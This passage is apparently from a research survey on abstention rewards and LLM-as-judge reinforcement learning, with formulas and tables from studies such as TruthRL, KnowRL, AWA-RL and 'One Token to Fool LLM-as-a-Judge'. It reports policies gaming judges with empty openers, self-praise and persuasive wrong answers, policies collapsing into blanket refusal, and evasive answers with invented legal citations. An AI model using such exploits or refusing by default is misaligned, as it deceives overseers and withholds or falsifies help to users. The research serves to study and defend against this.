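*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a correct answer +2, a wrong one −1 and a refusal +1, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. If p is the probability of answering correctly, answering earns 3p − 1 on average, which exceeds the reward for refusing only when p is above a threshold of 2/3. A model that would be right 60% of the time therefore earns more by refusing. KnowRL also rewards supported facts in the reasoning. Amatya and colleagues describe this term as applying only to wrong answers, which would reduce the penalty for them. If half the facts in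 a wrong answer's reasoning were supported, it would score −0.5, and the threshold would fall to 0.6.

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else has a threshold of zero. Guessing is better than abstaining if it has any chance of being right, and a hopeless guess scores the same as abstaining, so this reward never favours "I don't know".

GRPO applies the rule by comparing the answers in each group. Suppose correct answers score +1, wrong ones −1 and abstentions 0, so the policy should answer only when its chance of being correct is above 0.5. If its four answers to a question score 1, −1, −1 and 0, the mean is −0.25 and the advantages are about +1.51, −0.90, −0.90 and +0.30. The update makes abstaining more probable because the policy was right in only one of three attempts, which is below the threshold. It increases the probability of the correct answer more, because that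 answer has a larger advantage.

In standard GRPO, only the relative spacing of the three rewards matters. Yue and Vance score accepted answers 1, rejected answers 0 and abstentions 0.5. Scores of 1, −1 and 0 have the same relative spacing, so they produce the same advantages.

The rule describes an ideal policy that accurately estimates its own chance of being right. A real policy can approximate it only if it can distinguish questions it is likely to answer correctly from those it isn't.

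### How closely training follows the threshold

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the three-valued reward of +1, 0 and −1 with a binary one that gives −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions. They trained on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and used a language model to check the answers. They also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5. The table shows results on CRAG for Llama-3.1-8B with access to retrieved documents. The thresholds were calculated from the formula above, and some of the percentages by subtraction from the published scores.

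| Abstention reward | Threshold | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| −1 (binary reward) | 0 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The binary reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.50 removed 7.5 points of wrong answers and only 1.1 points of correct ones. Raising it to 0.75 removed another 3.6 points of wrong answers but 6.1 points of correct ones, so most of the additional abstentions replaced answers that would have been right. This is expected under the rule, because the additional abstentions are on questions that the policy answers correctly between half and three quarters of the time.

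Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining is best. Their main measure, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, uses the same values as that reward and therefore favours it. If each abstention counted as half a correct answer, the policy trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher than the one trained with 0, at 51.6 against 49.2. The right value depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer in the intended use.

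The reduction in hallucinations looks solid. Three large models from different developers judged the final answers, and their estimates of the hallucination rate ranged from 18.2% to 20.2%. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, the policy abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%, whereas the policy with the binary reward was wrong on nearly all of them. The loss of correct answers is larger where the model can answer few of the questions. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, Qwen2.5-7B without retrieval went from 76.7% wrong answers to 5.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 7.9% to 3.6%.

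Ren and colleagues tested a threshold of zero by changing KnowRL's refusal reward from +1 to −1. They used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 300 questions from SimpleQA, a difficult set of short factual questions. The untrained model answered 78.0% of the questions wrongly and refused 20.3%. With the refusal reward at +1, training lowered wrong answers to 57.7% and raised refusals to 40.7%. With −1, the model became more cautious early in training but then returned to guessing, and ended with 78.7% wrong answers. Guessing was the better strategy under this reward, since a refusal earned no more than a wrong answer, although Ren and colleagues call the result reward hacking.

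The same experiment shows that training can fall far short of the rule. The model was right on only about 2% of the questions, so with a threshold of 2/3 it should have refused nearly all of them, but it still answered almost 60%.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found that models respond very differently to the same reward. They trained Qwen3-4B and IBM's Granite-3.3-2B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with an added "I don't know" option. Correct answers earned +1 and wrong ones −1. A program compared the chosen letter with the answer key, so no judge model was involved.

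| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so with a threshold of 0.25, abstaining has no advantage even when the model knows nothing. Neither model abstained at that threshold. At 0.5, Qwen lost few correct answers, but the weaker Granite model lost most of its correct answers, so an abstention reward that works for one model can work badly for another. The test set contained only about 100 questions, so small differences between rows mean little, but the jump in Granite's abstentions from 7% to 78% is far too large to be chance.

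### An unreliable judge moves the threshold

So far, the calculation has assumed that correct answers always earn c and wrong ones always earn w. With a fallible judge, the policy's reward depends on what the judge accepts. Suppose an accepted answer earns +1, a rejected one −1 and an abstention 0. Let t be the judge's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate. The judge accepts an answer with probability pt + (1 − p)f, so answering earns

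2 × [pt + (1 − p)f] − 1

on average. If f is below one half and t is above f, this exceeds 0 when

p > (0.5 − f) / (t − f)

The next table applies the formula to three invented judges. The last column gives the abstention reward, t + f − 1, that would bring the threshold back to 0.50.

| Judge | t | f | Threshold | Corrected abstention reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |
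| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.18 | +0.35 |
| Strict | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.82 | −0.35 |

The accurate judge leaves the threshold where the designer put it, because its two kinds of error balance. If the policy has a 30% chance of being right, the lenient judge accepts its answer 56.5% of the time. Answering then earns an average reward of +0.13, so the policy learns to answer such questions even though 70% of its answers to them are hallucinations. With the strict judge, the policy learns to abstain even when it has a 70% chance of being right, because the judge accepts its answer only 43.5% of the time and answering earns −0.13 on average.

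If the judge errs often enough, the policy's knowledge no longer affects whether answering earns more than abstaining. When f is above one half, even an answer that is certainly wrong earns more on average than abstaining. Zhou measured a judge on school mathematics with a false-positive rate of about 0.65, which would give such an answer an average reward of +0.30. When t is below one half and f is lower still, even an answer that is certainly correct earns less on average than abstaining.

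These figures assume that the judge's two error rates are the same for every question, that the judge always recognises an abstention, and that the policy maximises its expected reward. Real judges are probably more lenient towards some wrong answers than others. The correction in the last column requires measuring t and f against the truth, and it works only as long as they stay the same. If training shifts the policy towards wrong answers that the judge accepts, f rises and the correction becomes too small.

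Wei and colleagues report a result on factual questions that is consistent with a strict judge. When they replaced the language model that checked the answers with a simple rule-based checker, the policy abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions. Its hallucination rate was only 3.6%, but its published scores imply that it gave almost no correct answers. They do not report either checker's error rates, but the policy probably abstained so often because the rules rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, which would lower t.

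### Collapse into refusal

The threshold can't explain every case of over-abstention. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions that require several Wikipedia searches, such as those in MuSiQue. A larger model compared each answer with a reference, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the reward for a refusal was also 0, the policy ended with 49.3% correct answers. When it was 0.05, the policy refused 99.9% of the questions and answered none correctly.

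With a refusal reward of 0.05, refusing scores better on average only when the chance of answering correctly is below 5%, so a model able to answer about half the questions should hardly ever refuse. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to refusal being easier than a long search. The way GRPO calculates advantages probably contributed. Early in training, most searches fail. If three attempts fail and the fourth is a refusal, the scores are 0, 0, 0 and 0.05. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the refusal an advantage of +1.73. A correct answer that scored 1 when the others scored 0 would have the same advantage, because the size of the gap cancels out when a group has only two different scores. The difference between a refusal reward of 0.05 and one of 0.9 matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and refusals.

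A correct answer in the group would discourage refusal. With scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0.05, the refusal's advantage is about −0.50. But as refusals become more common, each group contains fewer attempts and is less likely to include a correct one. If the policy is right 20% of the time, a group with four attempts has a 59% chance of including at least one correct answer, compared with 20% for a group with one attempt.

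Eventually every answer in a group is a refusal. These answers all get the same score, so GRPO has no signal to move the policy back towards answering, even on questions it could get right. A KL penalty could still pull the policy towards the reference model, but Zhang and colleagues had removed it to encourage exploration. Without it, the policy can recover only if it attempts an answer and gets it right, which is very rare when 99.9% of its answers are refusals.

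Training the model to search before reinforcement learning prevented the collapse. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model, so early groups were more likely to contain correct answers. With a refusal reward of 0.2, the policy then refused 23.9% of questions and answered 48.8% correctly. Even at 0.8, it refused only 44.1%. This kind of preparation doesn't always help. KnowRL also had a preparatory stage, but it still collapsed into refusal when Amatya and colleagues retrained it with the released learning rate.

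Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had effects that were just as unpredictable. When these questions made up 30% of the data and refusals received no separate reward, the unprepared policy refused 52.2% of test questions, while the prepared one refused only 1.8%.

The opposite problem arises when the policy never says "I don't know", because the reward can't reinforce an answer that never appears. On a set of open-ended mathematics problems, Jha and colleagues' Granite model abstained 0.03% of the time before training and 0% after training with an abstention reward of −0.25. To make the model abstain sometimes, they first fine-tuned it on medical questions, replacing a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, it abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems, and wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%.

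This policy gave 35% correct answers, compared with 66% for the policy trained without the preparatory step. Teaching abstention in this way therefore probably lowered the share of correct answers by closer to 30 points than to the 11 points in Jha and colleagues' comparison with the untrained model, which gave 46% correct answers.

### Adjusting the reward to the question

A fixed abstention reward treats easy and hard questions alike. Zhang and colleagues instead base it on the model's prior ability, in a method called AWA-RL. Before this training starts, they measure how often a version of the model that never abstains gets each question right. If that share is s, the basic refusal reward is

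1 − s^γ

where γ, which they call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. They replace any s below 0.05 with 0.05. At γ = 0.2, a refusal earns about 0.45 on a question the model almost never gets right, 0.13 on one it gets right half the time and 0.02 on one it gets right nine times in ten. Lower values of γ reduce the refusal reward and encourage more attempts.

The program also compares the refusal rate in each batch of training questions with the rate that these estimates predict. It lowers the refusal reward, to as low as −1, if the policy refuses too often, and raises it if the policy refuses too rarely. The program has to make this adjustment early, because once every answer to a question is a refusal, they all receive the same penalty and their advantages from this reward are still zero.

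| Training | Correct (%) | Refused (%) | Correct when answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared, no refusal reward | 49.3 | 1.7 | 50.0 |
| Unprepared, fixed refusal reward of 0.05 | 0 | 99.9 | 0 |
| Unprepared, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 | 45.9 | 24.6 | 59.1 |
| Prepared, no refusal reward | 55.2 | 1.2 | 55.9 |
| Prepared, fixed refusal reward of 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 64.9 |
| Prepared, AWA-RL with γ = 0.25 | 50.9 | 22.5 | 66.4 |
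| Prepared, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 19.2 | 66.2 |

The unprepared model learned a working policy with AWA-RL and a useless one without it. For the prepared model, wrong answers fell from 43.6% to 27.9% with γ = 0.2, while correct answers fell by 2.3 points. But much of this improvement comes from having any refusal reward at all. At a similar refusal rate, AWA-RL with γ = 0.25 beat the fixed reward of 0.2 by only about two points in correct answers and 1.5 points in accuracy when answering. Zhang and colleagues tested only one model on one kind of task.

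They also point out a risk of tying the reward for refusal to the model's prior ability. Language models tend to know less about minority cultures and topics documented mainly in less widely used languages. The method rewards refusal most where the model did worst, so people who ask about these subjects could get "not enough information" more often than other users.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the preliminary measurement by estimating p from the group itself, as the share of attempted answers that were correct. Under the three-valued reward, it sets the ideal abstention reward at 1 − 2p. Using this reward directly would weaken the reinforcement of correct answers when they are rare and most need it. In the earlier group with scores of 1, −1, −1 and 0, p is 1/3, so the abstention would earn 1/3 instead of 0. This would raise the group's mean and lower the correct answer's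 advantage from 1.51 to 1.35. *TIAR* therefore calculates the advantages with the ordinary rewards and then adds 1 − 2p to the abstention's advantage alone, which rises from 0.30 to 0.63 in this example.

Pan and colleagues' formula has the same fixed threshold of 0.5 that they criticise in the three-valued reward. Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, and their reward for "I don't know", 1 − 2p, exceeds this exactly when p is below 0.5. The formula does change how strongly the update favours the better option. The measured benefit is also small. TIAR beat the ordinary three-valued reward on 17 of 31 sets of test questions, in a single training run of 20 steps. Adding only 0.3 times the adjustment made results much worse than adding none or all of it, which suggests that the runs were unstable.

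### Training the policy to state its confidence

People also differ in how much risk they accept. A student making up quiz questions may want a guess where a doctor would prefer no answer. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train one policy that adapts to a threshold given by the user. They put a number r between 0 and 1 in each prompt, told the model to answer only if its confidence was above r, and set the rewards to match:

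correct = 1, abstention = 0, wrong = −r / (1 − r)

Substituting these values into the threshold formula gives r. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9.

The reward set the right incentive, but Qwen3-4B did not learn to follow it. After GRPO on mathematics problems, the model abstained about as often whatever threshold the prompt stated. It abstained too often even at r = 0, where guessing carries no penalty, and was still overconfident at r = 1. Wu and colleagues blame noise from changing the threshold at random during training. GRPO probably made this worse, since the size of the penalty cancels out in groups with only two different scores.

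Their second method removes the decision to abstain from the policy. The policy always answers and states a confidence q, and a program withholds the answer if q is below the user's threshold. Averaging the reward over all possible thresholds gives

reward = 2qv − q²

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, while a wrong one loses 0.81. At a confidence of 0.1, a correct answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one loses only 0.01. If the policy's real chance of being right is p, the average reward is 2qp − q², which is highest when q equals p. Overstating and understating confidence both lower the reward, and the best achievable value, p², rises as the policy gets more questions right.

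This method worked much better on mathematics. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, Wu and colleagues measured how much abstention improved the ratio of correct to wrong answers across all thresholds. On their logarithmic scale, the trained 4-billion-parameter model gained 0.802 and GPT-5 gained 0.207. With no abstention, the trained model solved 39.5% of the problems, against 36.1% for a version trained only to be correct, so better calibration didn't reduce its accuracy. GPT-5 solved 68.0%, but its gain was smaller because the measure compares each model with itself and so reflects how well a model recognises its errors, whatever its overall accuracy.

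Wu and colleagues tested the model, which was trained only on mathematics, on the factual questions in SimpleQA. It could answer about 6% of them correctly both before and after training. With a confidence threshold of one half, the share of questions on which it either answered correctly or withheld a wrong answer rose from 14% to 54%. The ability to withhold wrong answers therefore carried over in part to factual questions, but the model still gave many wrong answers.

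The mathematics problems had answers that a program could check, so the method has not been tested with a fallible judge. With such a judge, v would record whether the judge accepted the answer, and the policy would maximize its expected reward by stating the chance of acceptance, pt + (1 − p)f, as its confidence. On a question the policy gets right 30% of the time, the lenient judge from the earlier example would train it to state a confidence of 56.5%. A user who set the threshold at one half would then receive answers to such questions, even though they are usually wrong.

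### Abstaining from part of a long answer

A long answer usually mixes facts the model knows with details it doesn't, so refusing the whole answer also withholds the known facts. Wu and colleagues extended their method by having the policy state its confidence in each step of a mathematical solution and marking doubtful steps for the reader. Training supplied a verdict only on the final result, so they had to combine the step confidences into one.

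Multiplying the step confidences can hide overconfidence. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, which is reasonable for a solution that is probably wrong, but 80% may be far too high for the faulty steps. When the lowest step confidence was used instead, the policy could reach 11% only by giving at least one step a confidence of 11%. This version separated correct from incorrect steps better than multiplying did.

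*Only Say What You Know* applies the same idea to factual answers without reinforcement learning. A reasoning model works through a question, and a search-based checker marks each step as reliable or unreliable according to how many of its claims the evidence supports. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to omit or soften anything based on unreliable steps. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to label its own reasoning steps and base its answers on the reliable ones. In a second stage, a stronger model trained the same way guides smaller models on text they have written themselves.

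The evaluation scores answers from 0 to 100, combining the precision of their claims with the number of supported claims. Averaged over five test sets, Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 before training, 69.1 after the first stage and 70.6 after the second. Reinforcement learning gave 65.2 with the VeriScore reward and 65.8 with the binary retrieval-augmented reward. Training the model to abstain from whole answers gave 30.2.

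Whole-answer abstention scored low partly because the measure gives zero to any answer with no supported claims, even if declining was sensible. The comparison with reinforcement learning is more informative, but VeriScore both labelled the training examples and scored the final answers, so some of the gain could come from learning what VeriScore accepts.

### Avoiding an answer without saying "I don't know"

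All of these rewards assume that the scoring procedure can recognise an abstention, but a policy can also write at length without committing to an answer. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a reward that counted citations, legal vocabulary and length. The experiment shows what can happen when a reward doesn't penalise leaving a question unanswered. It doesn't show a policy fooling a judge, because the reward didn't use one.

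Sahoo and Shenk tested the model on 320 yes/no questions from LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning tasks. Before training, it gave a definite answer to 90.0% of them, and its overall accuracy was 50.0%. After training, it answered only 10.9%, and overall accuracy fell to 7.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 55.6% to 65.7%. They take this as a sign that the model had become evasive without losing ability. However, the 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers, too few to show a real improvement.

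The evasive answers also contained hallucinations. After training, 89.3% of the model's citations were implausible, and many were slightly altered names of real landmark cases. A scoring procedure that checked only for a yes or no would have counted most of these answers as abstentions and missed the invented cases.

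## How a model learns errors that the judge accepts

An answer can pass the judge because it is correct or because the judge misses an error. The acceptance rate adds these two cases together:

acceptance rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. The equation holds at any point in training. If the judge gives a score instead of a verdict, the same equation applies with the average scores of correct and wrong answers in place of the two rates.

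Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and the judge passes 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The acceptance rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. Training could raise it to 0.80 by making 80% of the answers correct while the judge's rates stay the same. Training could also reach 0.80 by leaving accuracy at 50% and changing the wrong answers so that the judge passes 70% of them. The average reward is the same in both cases, so a researcher can't tell them apart from the reward alone.

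Training can also raise the true-positive rate, for instance by teaching the policy to put its final answer where the judge is more likely to detect it. This is harmless, but in the example it could not raise the acceptance rate above 0.70.

A weak policy gains more from making its errors convincing than a strong one does. If the judge's false-positive rate rises by one percentage point, the acceptance rate rises by 0.8 points for a policy that is wrong 80% of the time, but by only 0.1 points for one that is wrong 10% of the time.

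Subtracting accuracy from both sides of the equation gives the judge–truth gap:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × (1 − true-positive rate)

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge passes, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. In the example, the gap starts at 0.15. It falls to 0 if the policy becomes more accurate and doubles to 0.30 if the policy's errors become more convincing. When the gap falls to 0 in this example, the judge still passes some wrong answers, but it rejects equally many correct ones.

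The gap between the judge's pass rate and the policy's accuracy can't exceed 1 − accuracy, the share of answers that are wrong. A judge that accepted every answer would have a gap of 0.90 with a policy that is right 10% of the time, but only 0.05 with one that is right 95% of the time. A small gap may therefore reflect an accurate policy more than a reliable judge, so assessing the judge requires measuring its false-positive rate directly.

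A policy can raise the judge's false-positive rate with surface exploits or persuasive errors. A surface exploit is a feature of the text that gets the judge to accept an answer almost regardless of the question. A persuasive error is a specific wrong answer that looks correct.

### Surface exploits

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) reports an extreme surface exploit, discovered when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. The policy nevertheless stopped solving the problems. Its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only phrases that introduce a solution, which the judge kept rewarding.

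The researchers then tested ten empty responses, some only a punctuation mark or a blank space, on several judges that were all given the correct answer. The table shows how often the judges accepted them, averaged over the ten responses. The first set of questions includes factual ones, so the results are not limited to mathematics.

| Judge | Many subjects (%) | Open-domain reasoning (%) | GSM8K (%) | All five test sets (%) |
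|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 14.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| The same, with empty openers in its training data | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted empty responses more often than those with 7 and 14 billion, which combined good judgment with few false positives. Removing the question from the judge's prompt lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's false positive rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. A plausible explanation is that the large judge had been solving the problem itself and comparing its own solution with the correct answer. Removing the question helped less on open-domain reasoning,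 where the rate fell from 62.3% to 50.1% and a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the same model's rate on the multi-subject questions from 51.4% to 5.3% but raised its rate on GSM8K to 95.5%.

Zhao and colleagues propose retraining the judge. They took an existing set of 160,000 answers with verdicts and added 20,000 model-written answers cut off after the first sentence, all labelled as wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this data almost never accepted the ten empty responses, although none of them appeared in its training data. It agreed with human verdicts about as well as a judge trained without the extra examples. As the table shows, ordinary training as a judge had already lowered the average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, so the added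 examples account for only the rest of the drop. A policy under training can try far more than ten responses, so it may find others that the judge accepts, even if the rate on these ten is low.

A model can also use a surface exploit while making a real attempt at the task. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained models to predict what a computer environment, such as a terminal or a search engine, would return after a given action. A judge model scored each prediction for factuality, consistency and other qualities. The policy learned to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions and to insert praise for its own output, such as statements that an operation had succeeded and every field was correct. These additions raised the score without making the predictions more accurate.

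The team took three measures against this. A tenth of the reward came from a program that checks some predictions exactly, and self-praise can't influence that part. The judge's instructions required an exact match for content with only one correct form, but not for more open content. Finally, a program extracted the prediction before judging, so the judge never saw the policy's reasoning.

The usual pipeline for scoring biographies offers some protection against self-praise because it extracts checkable claims and ignores the rest of the text. A judge that reads the whole answer lacks this protection. A reward that requires supported claims easily excludes empty answers, but a reward that penalises only contradictions does not, because an empty answer contains no claims to contradict.

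### Persuasive errors in school mathematics

Persuasive errors are harder to notice because each one is an ordinary wrong answer. Wang (2026) studied how quickly and how far policies learn them in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using two Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Wang first fine-tuned both on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K. The smaller model then solved 33% of 200 held-out problems, and the larger solved 61%.

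Wang trained the policies using GRPO, with no KL penalty, against frozen, reference-free judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Wang paired the smaller policy with seven judges and the larger one with five, and ran each of the 12 pairings two to four times. The judge received a problem and a solution, with a prompt to answer yes or no to whether the final answer was correct. The reward was based on the judge's relative probabilities for "yes" and "no", calibrated on answers from before training.

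For each pairing, Wang set an acceptance threshold at which the judge passed 80% of the correct answers before training. He then measured how much the false-positive rate rose as a share of how much it could rise:

fooled fraction = (false-positive rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate)

The fooled fraction is the increase in the share of wrong answers that the judge passes, divided by the largest increase possible. It is 0 if the judge passes the same share as at the start and 1 if it passes every wrong answer. For example, the Qwen judge with 3 billion parameters initially passed 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and later passed about 86%, so the fooled fraction is (0.86 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265), or about 0.81. The onset is the training step at which the fraction first reaches 0.3 for two consecutive five-step windows, and the plateau is the fraction's average over steps 101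 to 150.

The table also gives each judge's skill before training as an AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A judge that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. The last three columns describe held-out answers after 150 training steps. The gap is acceptance minus accuracy.

| Policy | Judge | AUC | Onset (step) | Plateau | Accuracy | Acceptance | Gap |
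|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
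| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.702 | 18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | – | – |
| 1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.697 | 34 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.677 | 17 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.56 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never rose by more than 0.04 during training. With the best judge, accuracy ended where it had started. With the weakest judges it fell sharply, in one case from 0.33 to 0.02. By then that judge accepted practically every answer, so the gap between acceptance and accuracy was about 0.98, the largest possible at that accuracy. Once a judge accepts nearly everything, correct answers earn hardly any more reward than wrong ones, so the reward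 no longer keeps the policy from becoming less accurate.

To find out whether the judges were responsible, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose by 0.054, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.096. The training procedure could therefore improve this policy, and it failed to do so with the judges because of the reward they gave. The smaller policy gained only 0.022, which could be chance, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. The weaker judges probably did cause its accuracy to fall, since it stayed near 0.32 when the answer key was the reward.

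A researcher who looked only at answers written during training might have missed the problem, because their accuracy rose for a time in 11 of the 12 pairings. For the larger policy with the Qwen judge of 3 billion parameters, for example, it rose from 0.51 to 0.74. The policy samples its training answers with some randomness, whereas the held-out test used the most probable token at each step. After 50 steps, this policy's accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 0.23 with randomness but by only 0.035 without it, a change small enough to be due to chance. Training had mainly made the random samples agree with the answers the policy already gave without randomness. The same happened early in training when the answer key supplied the reward, so this rise is not in itself a sign of hacking.

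### What the accepted errors look like

One of the accepted answers was to a problem in which Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. The Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters gave this answer a score of 0.82 out of 1.

Wang and a language-model agent read 20 answers from each pairing that the judge had accepted but the answer key marked as wrong. The agent also classified the first error in each of the 220 answers from 11 of the pairings. The first error was a wrong plan, such as a missing step or the wrong operation, in 127 answers, a calculation error in 54, and a misread quantity in 28. The answers were fluent. In these 11 pairings, they were also shorter on average than the wrong answers that the judge rejected, so the policies had not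 simply learned to write more.

The judge accepts some wrong answers from the start, and GRPO makes answers like them more probable, so the policies also didn't have to invent a new kind of answer. For one problem, the smaller policy had written two wrong solutions before training, and the judge had accepted one of them with a score of 0.32. At step 22, the policy gave a different wrong solution that scored 0.68.

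Some of the answers marked wrong were correct. The marking program reads the last number in a solution, so it misread one that ended with "240 oysters in 2 hours". Among 300 accepted answers from six pairings, 17 were correct, and 12 of these came from the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Correcting for this lowers that pairing's plateau from 0.41 to 0.37 and hardly affects the others.

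Errors learned against one judge partly fooled another. Llama-3.2-3B rescored wrong answers that had been accepted in the runs with Qwen judges. Answers learned against the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama, while those learned against the two stronger judges fooled it to some extent. A policy may have to find more generally convincing errors to get past a better judge, although the answers learned against the strongest judge included some of the correct ones that had been misread as wrong.

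### The judge's skill or its lead over the policy

The depth of hacking could depend on how good the judge is, or on how far it is ahead of the policy. If the lead is what matters, a researcher would need a better judge each time the policy improved. Wang measured the lead as

lead = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy before training)

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x / (1 − x).

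Judges with a higher AUC tended to have lower plateaus, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between lead and plateau was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero. Neither AUC nor lead was clearly correlated with onset.

Two comparisons that Wang specified in advance also count against the explanation that a wider lead slows hacking. In one, the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a lead of 2.40, and the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a lead of 1.49. The first pairing reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 after roughly 26 steps, while the second took roughly 90. The other comparison gave the same result with a smaller difference.

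The 12 pairings still can't show whether skill or lead better predicts the plateau. For any one policy, the accuracy term in the formula is constant, so skill and lead rank its judges in the same order. Only a comparison between policies can distinguish the two explanations, and Wang had only two policies. The interval for the difference between the two plateau correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so he could not rule out that skill and lead predict the plateau equally well. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the pairings as independent even though they share policies and judges.

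Every judge except Qwen3-0.6B was also at least as large as its policy. Qwen3-0.6B solved about as many problems as the 1.5-billion-parameter policy it judged, so its results do not show what happens when the judge is clearly less capable than the policy. Its plateau was about the same as the weakest Qwen2.5 judge's, but both were so close to 1 that there was little room for a difference.

Larger Qwen, Llama and OLMo judges each did better than smaller ones from the same family, but size did not predict the plateau across families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the plateau for the smaller policy was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. The best of these judges was from the same family as the policy but was also the most skilled, so this comparison can't show whether sharing a family helped or hurt.

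### Judges that reason before they score

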